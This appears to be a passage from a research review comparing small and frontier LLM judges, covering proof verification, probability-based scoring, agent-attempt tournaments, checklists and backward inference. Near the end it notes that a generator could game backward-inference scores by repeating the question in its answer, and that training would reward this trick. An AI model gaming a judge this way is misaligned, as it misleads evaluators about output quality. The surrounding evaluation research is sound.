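A judge can be marked wrong for correctly rejecting a proof if the human grader missed the error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, using IMO-GradingBench, one of the datasets that Naik and colleagues used. They collected proofs that a judge had rejected but the dataset marks as correct, and read the judge's objections themselves.

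| Judge | Cases read | Real, critical error | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

In these small samples, about half or more of the strong models' apparent false rejections were correct, while nearly all of the small model's were real mistakes. Scores on this dataset therefore understate how well the strong judges perform, and label errors may explain part of the small models' apparent parity. Naik and colleagues' ensemble had the lowest false rejection rate of any judge on IMO-GradingBench, but that result is less impressive if some of the frontier models' rejections were justified.

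The procedure that produced these cases is a second test of whether a small judge can match a frontier model. Huang and colleagues have the judge check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full proof in view. The judge makes at most seven checks, and the system rejects the proof as soon as one finds a critical error. Naik and colleagues' rule is far more lenient, requiring five objections to reject a proof.

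With this procedure, Qwen3-30B rose from 0.52 to 0.79 on balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two shares that balanced accuracy averages. GPT-5-mini scored 0.78 when asked once. The small model's checks cost about half a cent per proof, against 0.6 cents for GPT-5-mini's single call, but took 31 seconds instead of 6. GPT-5-mini is a mid-sized model, so matching it took less improvement than matching a frontier model would. The prompts for the halves and quarters are nearly identical, which suggests that directing a small judge to one passage at a time can provide some of the benefit of specialised prompts.

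### One prompt, different judges

Mahdavi and colleagues are more sceptical about what better prompts can do. They gave three ready-made prompts to several judges and took the majority of five verdicts on each proof. The first is a general prompt for reviewing solutions step by step. The second, from the Open Proof Corpus, tolerates small slips and passes any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. The third, written for an AI system that solves Olympiad problems, accepts a proof only if every step is rigorously justified.

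The approximate rates below come from their results on 429 ProofBench proofs. They counted a proof as correct if it scored 6 or 7 points, and about 22% did.

| Judge and prompt | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, general | 87% | 48% | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B, tolerant | 91% | 40% | 76% |
| Qwen3-30B, rigorous | 56% | 5% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, general | 67% | 9% | 79% |
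| GPT-OSS-120B, tolerant | 79% | 8% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, rigorous | 26% | 0.4% | 63% |

For Qwen3-30B, the tolerant and rigorous prompts are equally accurate overall but lead to opposite mistakes. The rigorous prompt makes GPT-OSS-120B much less accurate, because the model already accepts few flawed proofs and the extra strictness makes it reject most of the correct ones. So a prompt that works for one judge can fail for another. The choice of prompt also changes which model does better. The smaller model beats the larger one by 12 points with the rigorous prompt but loses by 9 or 10 with the tolerant one.

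This evidence suggests that much of a prompt's effect is to set how strict the judge is. A prompt that changed only strictness would help a judge accept or reject a proof, but not choose the best of several, because that depends only on how the judge ranks them. Two other experiments by Mahdavi and colleagues are consistent with this. In one, the model compared several of its own judgements of a proof and picked the most convincing. This raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 46% to 54% for GPT-OSS-120B, but it didn't make the model better at choosing among proofs. In the other, they averaged the scores of different judge models, and the average was generally no better than the best single judge at choosing the best of eight proofs.

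Naik and colleagues measured only acceptance and rejection, so nobody knows whether their ensemble would improve selection. Its varied prompts did better than twelve copies of one prompt, even after the researchers set the threshold for the copies to its best value. That adjustment should have corrected any error in strictness, which suggests that strictness doesn't explain the ensemble's whole advantage.

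Training can remove much of the dependence on wording. Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning on proofs with human verdicts, then tested it on a harder collection in which correct proofs are rare. Before training, 23% of the proofs it accepted with the tolerant prompt were correct, against 58% with the rigorous one. After training, the figures were 54% and 50%. On problems with numerical answers, which can be checked directly, training barely raised the share of accepted solutions that were correct. The researchers suspect that training mostly taught the model to notice missing justifications and be stricter, and did not make it much better at following the mathematics.

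### Splitting the proof into steps

Several of the ensemble's prompts make the judge work through a proof piece by piece within a single call. Mahdavi and colleagues went further and had GPT-OSS-120B divide the proof into steps, judge each in a separate call, and accept the proof only if every step passed. This method accepted only 36% of correct proofs, down from 79%, and balanced accuracy fell from about 85% to 68%. When a proof has many steps, even occasional false alarms are enough to reject most correct proofs.

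Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, found a way to split proofs that avoids most of this damage. A model first rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each block separately and uses a final call to pick out the serious complaints. They compared this method with a plain judging prompt, using GPT-5.4 mini and eight attempts for each. On competition proofs, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method raised fewer false alarms. On research papers with known errors, it also found more of the errors. The final call seems to separate fatal flaws from quibbles, as the milder wording does in Naik and colleagues' ensemble.

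### Harder proofs

Naik and colleagues' result concerns problems for gifted school students. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, which experts trained to PhD level had also judged. GPT-OSS-120B, asked once, accepted 95% of the valid proofs but rejected only 39% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort accepted 79% and rejected 73%, so its balanced accuracy was 9 points higher. Claude Opus 4.8, another frontier model, did no better than GPT-OSS-120B.

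The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a 35-billion-parameter judge kept changing its verdict. In most of its mistakes, GPT-OSS-120B accepts a plausible argument with a hole in it, which is the kind of error the specialised prompts are meant to catch. Those prompts have not been tested on proofs at this level.

Kong and colleagues made a small model more accurate than a frontier model on these proofs, mostly by training it. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the judge that had helped choose the proofs, and trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 further proofs that models had repaired. The training rewarded it for giving the right reasons as well as the right verdict. On 94 proofs kept out of training, its balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 79%. It reached 82% when they ran it eight times and accepted a proof only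 if all eight verdicts were favourable. GPT-5.5, asked once, scored 72%. The test set is small, and the judge may have seen other attempts at some of the same problems, because the training proofs were for the benchmark's own problems.

Even a large panel of models can agree on a bad proof. NVIDIA's Nemotron system chose its answers to the 2026 IMO with the help of a panel of model verdicts, and a separate jury of models graded the proofs afterwards. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), both the panel and the jury gave credit to proofs of Problems 3 and 6 that received only one point each from the official graders. In Mahdavi and colleagues' test, GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 flawed Olympiad proofs, and neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five verdicts stopped it from accepting flawed proofs. Specialised prompts help when the model can recognise an error once directed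 to it, but some errors still go undetected.

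## What is gained by reading a judge's probabilities instead of its single score?

A specialised prompt changes what a judge looks for, but the developer still usually gets back one score or one word. A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then writes the most probable one or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A one-shot verdict keeps only the chosen token and discards the probabilities.

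Suppose a judge is about to grade two proofs on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof A | 5% | 55% | 40% | 4 | 4.35 |
| Proof B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 3.80 |

The expected score is the sum of each possible score times its probability. For proof A, that is 0.05 × 3 + 0.55 × 4 + 0.40 × 5 = 4.35. Proof A has the higher expected score even though the written scores tie. This takes no extra calls because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

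The same method works for a yes-or-no verdict. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They call the written verdict a "one-bit degradation" of this number, since a judge that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure both write "yes". With the number, developers can also adjust the threshold for accepting an answer. For example, someone protecting a library of proofs could accept only those with a "yes" probability above 95%.

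### Averaging over repeats and criteria

Kwok and colleagues built the most elaborate version of this method, in the July 2026 study that introduced pairwise accuracy on agent records above. Their judge sees a task and two records of agents attempting it. It analyses both in writing, then scores each on a 20-step scale, with a letter for each step so that one token holds the whole score. The final score for a record is

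R = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(g) × φ(g)

Here p(g) is the probability of score token g, and φ(g) is the number that token represents, so the innermost sum is the expected score from one call. R is the average of these expected scores over K repeated calls and C criteria.

In the example with one criterion and two calls, suppose the second call gives expected scores of 4.15 for proof A and 3.90 for proof B. Then R is 4.25 for A and 3.85 for B. With three criteria, the judge would do this for each one, and R would be the average of the three results. The calls give different scores because the judge writes a new analysis each time, and its probabilities depend on that analysis.

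Kwok and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model from 2025 that returns the probabilities of up to 20 candidates for each token. The records came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks that an agent does by typing commands.

| Change | Pairwise accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scores, from granularity 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| More calls, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
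| More criteria, from any single one to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The gains overlap, so they can't be added up. The experiment also used only 200 records, so differences of a point or two may be noise. "Granularity 1" probably means using only the top token, because a scale with one step can't rank anything.

The three criteria ask whether the agent met every requirement of the task, whether the final output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. Asking about three criteria also means making three times as many calls. Naik and colleagues compared their varied prompts with equally many copies of one prompt, but Kwok and colleagues report no such control, so some of the third gain may come from repetition. (Other ways of splitting a judgement don't always help.)

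The method also works on video. When Qwen 3.6 35B, an open model, judged pairs of robot videos, its accuracy was 70.8% with written scores, 81.5% with expected scores from one call, and 87.4% with expected scores from eight calls. An 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge robots reached 81.4%.

### One pair, judged 100 times

The query-optimize task shows what the finer reading does. The agent must rewrite a slow database query to run faster and produce the same output. Claude Opus 4.5 made two attempts, one successful and one failed. In the successful attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. In the failed one, it gave up on the original query twice, then ran it on a copy of the database with indexes added for speed. The query returns only 500 rows, and an index can change which tied rows are included, so this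 comparison was unsound. The new query failed the benchmark's hidden test.

In its written analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably identified the problem but often described it mildly, for example by calling the better attempt "slightly cleaner". Kwok and colleagues had the model judge the pair 100 times with each method. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows the results when each tie is settled by a coin toss.

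| Method | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right after coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| Expected score, 20 steps | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77 |

The gain to 77 should be measured from 56, not 12, because anyone choosing between two tied attempts can toss a coin. Reading the probabilities accounts for 13 of the 21 points gained, and the finer scale for the other 8. With only 100 runs, chance could explain those 8.

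The coarse judge also never preferred the wrong attempt, while the fine one did so 23 times. If a tie can trigger another call or a human review, the coarse judge may be the better choice. At the rates in the table, 16 coarse calls would all tie only 13% of the time (0.88 to the power of 16), and their average would favour the right attempt the remaining 87% of the time.

### Most of the gain comes from ties

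How ties are counted also matters for the results on the whole benchmark. Written scores tied on 26.7% of pairs with a single call and on 5.5% with 16 calls, while expected scores never tied. Kwok and colleagues point out that one call with expected scores, at 74.7%, matches 16 calls with written scores. But they seem to count a tie as a miss, because their test is whether the correct record scored strictly higher. Settling the ties left after 16 calls by coin toss would bring written scores to about 77.5%, the same as 16 calls with expected scores.

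A second figure in the paper fits this reading. Kwok and colleagues divide the average gap between correct and incorrect records by the standard deviation of that gap, which measures how cleanly the judge separates the two. Finer scoring raised this ratio only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps followed a bell curve, that increase would improve accuracy by less than one point, but the table shows a gain of 4.4 points. Most of the remaining gain probably comes from ties that no longer count as misses.

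Expected scores do help when ties get half credit, though. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, evaluated judges this way on two benchmarks of paired answers, and the expected score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. The results below are for judges that scored each answer separately, from 1 to 9, without reasoning first. "Reasoning" and "Chat Hard" are two parts of RewardBench, and Chat Hard consists of deliberately difficult pairs.

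| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench, all | Reasoning | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, top score | 71.9% | 72.2% | 64.8% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, expected score | 81.5% | 79.3% | 81.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o, top score | 80.5% | 84.0% | 80.3% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o, expected score | 83.2% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 79.8% |

The smaller model gains more because it ties more often. On RewardBench, Llama's most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of pairs, and its expected score was higher for the right answer in 69% of those ties. A coin toss would be right in 50%, so breaking ties this way adds 0.35 × 19, or nearly 7 points, almost the entire gain. GPT-4o tied on 17% of pairs and gained 4 points.

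This is one of the few direct tests of whether using a small model's probabilities can match a large model's single score. On MT-Bench and the reasoning pairs, Llama with expected scores is about a point ahead of GPT-4o with top scores, but on RewardBench as a whole it is nearly 5 points behind. The near tie on MT-Bench also depends on GPT-4o scoring each answer separately, which is a weak way to use it. When GPT-4o saw both answers at once, its top choice was right about 86% of the time, and no version of the small judge came near that.

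On Chat Hard, Llama is 19 points behind GPT-4o, and reading Llama's probabilities adds less than a point. The expected score helps when the model slightly favors the right answer but rounding to a single score hides the difference. If the model confidently favors the wrong answer, the expected score will too. The same thing probably happens on LLMBar, where small judges were misled by bad answers that look good.

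A model's internal activations can contain information about its errors that its probabilities don't. Gulati and Wunder had open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judge their own answers to mathematics problems. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations at the moment of the verdict. If a person can review only 5% of the answers, using the probe to pick the most doubtful ones catches more errors than using the "yes" probability in all six settings. The median increase in the share of all errors caught was 7.4 percentage points. The probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and it did worse on a dataset it hadn't been trained on.

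### Reasoning narrows the probabilities

A judge that has just written "the bijection is clearly valid" will put nearly all its probability on a high score. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this effect on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When Llama-3.1-8B explained itself first, the spread of its scores on RewardBench fell from 0.101 to 0.060. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7% with the expected score, and fell less, from 72.2% to 69.6%, with the most probable score.

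Reasoning can still help judges. These explanations were short, came from 2024 models, and were mostly about which answer people would prefer. In Subramanian's tests, which used hard questions with a definite answer, reasoning at length added 18 points to a small judge's accuracy. But after a long analysis, the final token's probabilities may show little uncertainty. If so, much of the judge's uncertainty will show up only as disagreement between calls, which is why the query-optimize judge could reverse its preference so often even with a 20-step scale. Repeated calls can average out this variation.

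### Are finer scales always better?

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of a dataset and a judge model. Expected scores ranked the answers better than top scores in most runs, which supports the basic method. The best scale varied, and each of the five came first somewhere. Choosing the scale for each combination on a separate set of labelled examples barely helped. It gave an average rank correlation with human scores of 0.187, against 0.181 for always using 1–10 and 0.149 for always using 1–5. (A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, so all of these are poor.)

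A finer scale also doesn't reliably reduce ties if the developer reads only the judge's most probable score. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, Llama's ties on RewardBench fell from 35% to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%. Models seem to use only a few of the numbers on the scale.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is weaker evidence against fine scales than it first appears. Six models and twelve graduate students scored 150 items, and the models agreed best with the students on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale. But the raters could use fractions on every scale, so 0–5 was not coarser than 0–10. The study also measured whether models and people gave the same number, which matters for grading but not for picking the better of two attempts.

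### Choosing among many attempts

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of attempts, and 20 attempts already make 190. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons with a Probabilistic Pivot Tournament. They first arrange the attempts in a random circle, and the judge compares each one with its two neighbours. Each attempt appears first in the prompt for one of these comparisons and second for the other, so a preference for either position cancels out on average. The attempts with the best results become pivots. The judge then compares every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another. With 20 attempts and three pivots, this takes at most 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons.

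Each comparison splits one win between the two attempts. The system rescales R to run from 0 to 1 and gives the first attempt 1 / (1 + e^−d) of the win, where d is its lead over the second. In the earlier example, 4.25 and 3.85 on a 5-point scale become 0.8125 and 0.7125, a lead of 0.1, so proof A gets 0.525 of the win and proof B gets 0.475. An attempt with a perfect score gets only 0.73 of the win against one with the lowest possible score, so these fractions are weights for adding up results, not realistic probabilities of being right. The attempt with the highest average share wins the tournament.

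Given 20 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, picking one at random gave a success rate of 52.6%. Picking with a tournament raised the rate to 66.2% with three pivots and 67.1% with nine, while comparing every pair raised it to 67.4%. The three-pivot tournament needed little more than a third as many comparisons as the full set of pairs, and its success rate was only about one percentage point lower.

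### Beating frontier systems is not beating a frontier judge

Kwok and colleagues' headline result is a success rate of 86.5% on Terminal-Bench, higher than every system on the public leaderboard at the time, including one using Claude Mythos that scored 82.0%. But the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was picking from five attempts at each task by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. A single attempt by GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.1% of the time, which was higher than the system using Claude Mythos even without the judge.

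| Benchmark | Generators | Average attempt | Judge's pick | Perfect pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.5, five attempts | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing code) | Three models, one attempt each | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

On Terminal-Bench, the judge gained 3.4 of the 9 points available. On SWE-Bench Verified, its picks beat the best of the three generators, Claude Opus 4.5, by 1.4 points, or 7 of the 500 tasks. In an earlier version of the work, posted in April, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar improvement with attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, from 81.8% to 86.4%.

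These results show that a small judge can improve on a much stronger generator by choosing among its attempts, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to supervise strong models with weak ones. They don't show whether the small judge picks better than a larger one, because no larger judge chose from the same attempts. The small judge also needs many calls. With eight repeats and three criteria, comparing all ten pairs of five attempts would take 240 calls per task.

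### The comparison with GPT-5.5

An appendix to the study comes closer to comparing judges directly. GPT-5.5 doesn't expose its token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues used its written scores, from 1 to 10. As a workaround, they also had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both records, then gave the analysis and the records to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced expected scores. They used the same pairs as in the experiment on repeated calls. The last column again gives half credit for ties.

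| Judge | Calls | Correct record strictly higher | Ties | With half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, expected score | 1 | 74.7% | 0% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, expected score | 16 | 77.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5, written score | 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.5, written score | 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 analysis, Gemini expected score | 1 each | 80.1% | 0% | 80.1% |
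| GPT-5.5 analysis, Gemini expected score | 16 each | 81.2% | 0% | 81.2% |

When ties get half credit, a single score from GPT-5.5 beats 16 calls to the smaller judge by about 3 points. It also beats the 78.3% that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached with three criteria. So in this test, the better procedure closed roughly half of a 6-point gap. By the paper's measure, the 16 calls come out ahead, 77.5% to 74.9%.

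Kwok and colleagues credit the workaround with a gain of 5.2 points over GPT-5.5's own scores, but here too, breaking ties with a coin toss does just as well at every number of calls they tried. The workaround does show that the larger model's analysis helps the smaller one, which improved from 74.7% to 80.1% in a single call.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared judges of different sizes on the same attempts, a comparison missing from the main results. Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and each judge scored every attempt separately and picked the one it scored highest. Random picks succeeded 21.6% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 56.2%. Two judges with 9 billion parameters reached 35.8% and 37.2%, while GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, reached 44.0%.

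Suvarna and colleagues did not read the judges' probabilities, though one of their examples suggests it might have helped. On a task where only one of the 32 attempts was correct, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of them as successes, and its pick was right 3% of the time, the same as choosing at random. GLM-5.2 found the correct attempt every time. Expected scores could have revealed the correct attempt if the small model was slightly more confident about it, but would have made no difference if the model was equally sure of all 31.

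## Which other ways of asking help, and which hurt?

If a judge is equally confident in a right and a wrong answer, reading its probabilities more finely won't help, but asking a different question might still separate the two. Researchers have asked judges to give a verdict before any reasoning, to assess one criterion per call, to guess the question from the answer, and to compare two attempts on a single aspect. Each change improved some results by ten points or more, but most made little difference or did harm with another task or model.

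### Answering at once

*SLMJury*, from June 2026, tests whether small judges should reason before giving a verdict. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Sixteen judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then judged all 64,824 answers in one or both of two settings. In the quick setting, a judge had ten tokens to write "Correct" or "Incorrect". In the other, it could first reason for up to 8,192 tokens. Thirteen judges ran in both settings. The other three always reason first, so they can't reach a verdict in ten tokens.

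Eight of the 13 judges did better on mathematics when they gave quick verdicts, while eight of the 13 did better on general reasoning when they reasoned first. The table shows results for four of the judges on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, and WinoGrande, a general reasoning benchmark where the task is to choose which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence.

| Judge | GSM-Plus, quick | GSM-Plus, reasoned | WinoGrande, quick | WinoGrande, reasoned |
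|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.0% | 85.5% | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7% | 91.6% | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.4% | 89.7% | 91.6% | 75.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97.0% | 90.3% | 93.9% | 92.7% |

The judges had the reference answer, and both prompts told them to compare final answers and ignore the generator's working. Checking whether two numbers match takes no reasoning, and reasoning can distract the judge. Qwen2.5-3B's extra mistakes were mostly on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong final answer. It followed the steps and marked the wrong answer correct, despite having the reference answer.

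Reasoning gained Qwen3-4B 23 points on WinoGrande, more than any other judge. The researchers attribute this to the several steps it takes to work out what a pronoun refers to. But the judge already had the correct option, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 85.9% with quick verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 points on the same benchmark by reasoning. So the gain probably reflects a quirk in Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts more than a general need for reasoning. The answer format may be the cause, since WinoGrande numbers its options 1 and 2, and the scoring program had to convert them to letters before comparing answers.

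Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations, six strong judges all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% after reasoning. Those scores are strangely low and close together for judges that only have to check whether two options match. A program produced the labels by extracting each generator's final answer from its text, and errors in that step would explain the scores better than all six judges separately lacking common sense.

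Quick verdicts therefore look like a good default when the judge has a reference answer and the answers are short. They use a tiny fraction of the output tokens that reasoning does. Reasoning matters far more without a reference answer, as Subramanian's results on JudgeBench showed.

The experiment doesn't answer the question in the paper's subtitle, "Can Small Language Models Judge as Well as Large Ones?" The best small judge, Phi-4, scored 89.6% across all eight benchmarks, but no large model judged the same answers. Large models were used only in a separate test on 80 conversations, where their scores were the standard to match. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason at length, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those scores, against 0.21 for Phi-4. But its closer agreement with large models didn't extend to human ratings of news summaries, where Phi-4 did slightly better,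 0.52 to 0.48.

### Several criteria in one call

Checking a whole list of grading criteria in one call takes the least compute, because the judge reads the output only once. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, also from June 2026, measures how this affects accuracy. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing an output with one criterion. Two groups of people independently marked whether the output met the criterion, then settled their disagreements. The outputs are research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400.

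The researchers tried batching with six judges on a fifth of the benchmark. The table shows how the balanced accuracy of five of them changed, in points, compared with one criterion per call.

| Judge | Reports, four criteria | Coding records, two criteria | Coding records, four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 |
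| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.8 | −1.9 | −15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −1.5 | −9.5 | −15.4 |

Batching criteria does a lot of harm when the judge grades coding records, but little when it grades reports. In a coding record, a criterion about tool use may require the judge to check every tool call, and the evidence for the next criterion is in other parts of the record.

The sizes of these drops are unreliable. Only 145 of the 843 coding items in the full benchmark are criteria that the agent failed to meet, so a fifth of the benchmark has about 29. The score also averages over four categories, some of which must contain only a few such items. A handful of changed verdicts can therefore move the score by several points, which may be why GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call and lost 15.4 with four. But every judge lost accuracy with four or five coding criteria per call, so the direction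 is fairly clear. This loss also fits Naik and colleagues' result on proofs, where one long prompt containing all their specialised checks did no better than a general one.

A larger judge still does better when each call asks about only one criterion. On the full benchmark, with single-criterion calls, Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1% on reports and GPT-5.4 scored 91.4%. The gap was wider on coding records, where they scored 71.6% and 89.4%. Someone else had already decided what to look for in both cases, so the hard part seems to be finding the evidence in a very long record, although the two kinds of criteria also differ in other ways.

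### Checklists from a larger model

ProfBench relied on experts to write its criteria, which is slow and expensive. A larger model can write them instead. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write yes-or-no checklists by six methods. Eight judges (GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) answered the checklist items before giving an overall verdict. They compared 885 pairs of answers from LLMBar and scored 250 single answers from InFoBench, another instruction-following benchmark. Each judge gave ten verdicts per case.

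On LLMBar, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues also tested a selective rule, in which the judge first gives ten verdicts without a checklist and receives one only if enough of those verdicts disagree. With a threshold of three, a 7–3 split triggers the checklist but an 8–2 split does not. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method.

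The rule's weakness is that a judge that makes the same mistake ten times never gets the checklist, so the extra effort goes to random errors rather than systematic ones. This matters on LLMBar, where small judges often choose the wrong answer consistently.

Selective use made no significant difference to the scoring of single answers in any of the 48 combinations. This may be partly because the human experts agreed too little with each other for a better procedure to match their scores closely. The correlation between their scores was only 0.35 on the easier half of InFoBench and 0.52 on the harder half.

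Some checklists also give the judge answers. One of the six methods prompts GPT-4o to write items with possible answers in mind, such as "Does the response state that Mount Everest's height is 8,849m?" The judge doesn't need to know Everest's height, because the larger model has supplied it. Part of a small judge's gain may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge, as it did when GPT-5.6 wrote reference answers for JudgeBench. If GPT-4o gets the fact wrong, the judge will probably mark down a correct answer.

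*RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking result for a very small judge. Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, graded answers against checklists and reached a correlation of 0.965 with human preferences, comparable to GPT-4o at less than a fiftieth of the cost. The method also weights the checklist items to fit human annotations, so the judge benefits from labelled data as well as from the checklist. The correlation almost certainly describes rankings of whole chatbots rather than verdicts on individual answers, since even experts agree far less than that about single answers. Many small mistakes can cancel out in a ranking, but that doesn't help someone who needs to know whether one particular answer is wrong.

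### Guessing the question from the answer

A good answer usually makes it clear what the question was. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) use this to score answers in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*. Instead of giving a verdict, the judge sees only the answer and infers the instruction that most plausibly produced it. A program then compares the inferred instruction with the real one and uses their similarity as the answer's score.

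The similarity measure is an F1 score on words, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two instructions. Suppose the real instruction is "Explain how vaccines train the immune system". From a good answer, the judge might infer "Explain how vaccines prepare the immune system". Each instruction has seven words and they share six, so the score is 12/14, or 0.86. From an answer that covers the history of vaccination instead, the judge might infer "Describe the history of vaccines". That has five words and shares two with the real instruction, so the score is 4/12, or 0.33.

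Wang and colleagues tested this on four parts of RewardBench 2 with 13 models of at most 8 billion parameters. Each model has to find the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. For comparison, the models also rated each answer separately, ranked all four at once, and compared them in pairs. The table gives averages over the 13 models.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Best of the three ordinary methods | Backward inference |
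|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 27.3% | 59.6% |
| Factuality | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 27.2% |
| Precise instructions | 18.0% | 23.3% |

The paper's main result is an average improvement of 79.6%, but this is a relative gain over baselines that mostly score below chance. OLMo2-1B averaged 1.7% when it compared answers in pairs, which is hard to explain unless most of its outputs contained no usable verdict. Backward inference is much better than guessing at spotting off-topic answers, but barely better on the other three parts, where it averages about 26%.

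This is because a judge can often infer the right question from a wrong answer, whereas an off-topic answer points to a different question. If an answer multiplies 17 by 24 incorrectly, the judge can still tell exactly what was asked. Some factual errors do change the inferred question. In one of the paper's examples, an answer gives pandas as the animal symbolising the United States, and a judge might infer that the question was about China. But the flawed Olympiad proof about polygons states its problem clearly and stays on topic, so it would probably get an excellent score.

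With backward inference, a small model nearly matches a large one on the Focus part. Qwen3-8B scored 72.2% this way, while GPT-4.1 scored 73.4% when asked directly, according to a public leaderboard. Backward inference raised GPT-4.1's score by less than two points, so Qwen3-8B was still within 3 points when both models used it.

Newer small models may also need this workaround less. In Subramanian's test on RewardBench 2, the newer Qwen3.5-4B scored 72.3% with plain questions and no reasoning, while no model in the backward-inference study averaged more than 39.7% by any method. The two tests used different parts of the benchmark, but the gap is large enough to suggest that newer small models can give usable direct verdicts where older ones couldn't.

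Backward inference has other limits. Wang and colleagues left out one-word answers, which reveal too little about the question, and unsafe requests, where the correct response is to refuse. A generator could also raise its score by repeating the question in its answer. When the researchers inserted a paraphrase of the question into a bad answer, accuracy fell, though backward inference still did better than the ordinary methods under comparable attacks. Training a model on backward scores would reward this trick. In the researchers' own training experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from an average of 62.3% on five benchmarks to 64.6% with backward scores from Qwen3-1.7B, and to 63.5% with ordinary ratings from Qwen3-1.7B.

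### Two attempts side by side

*Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) shows how judges with different instructions can choose among a generator's attempts. Each judge is a small model told to check one aspect, such as logical soundness or units, in a particular way, such as step by step. Each judge approves or rejects every attempt, and the attempt with the most approvals is selected.

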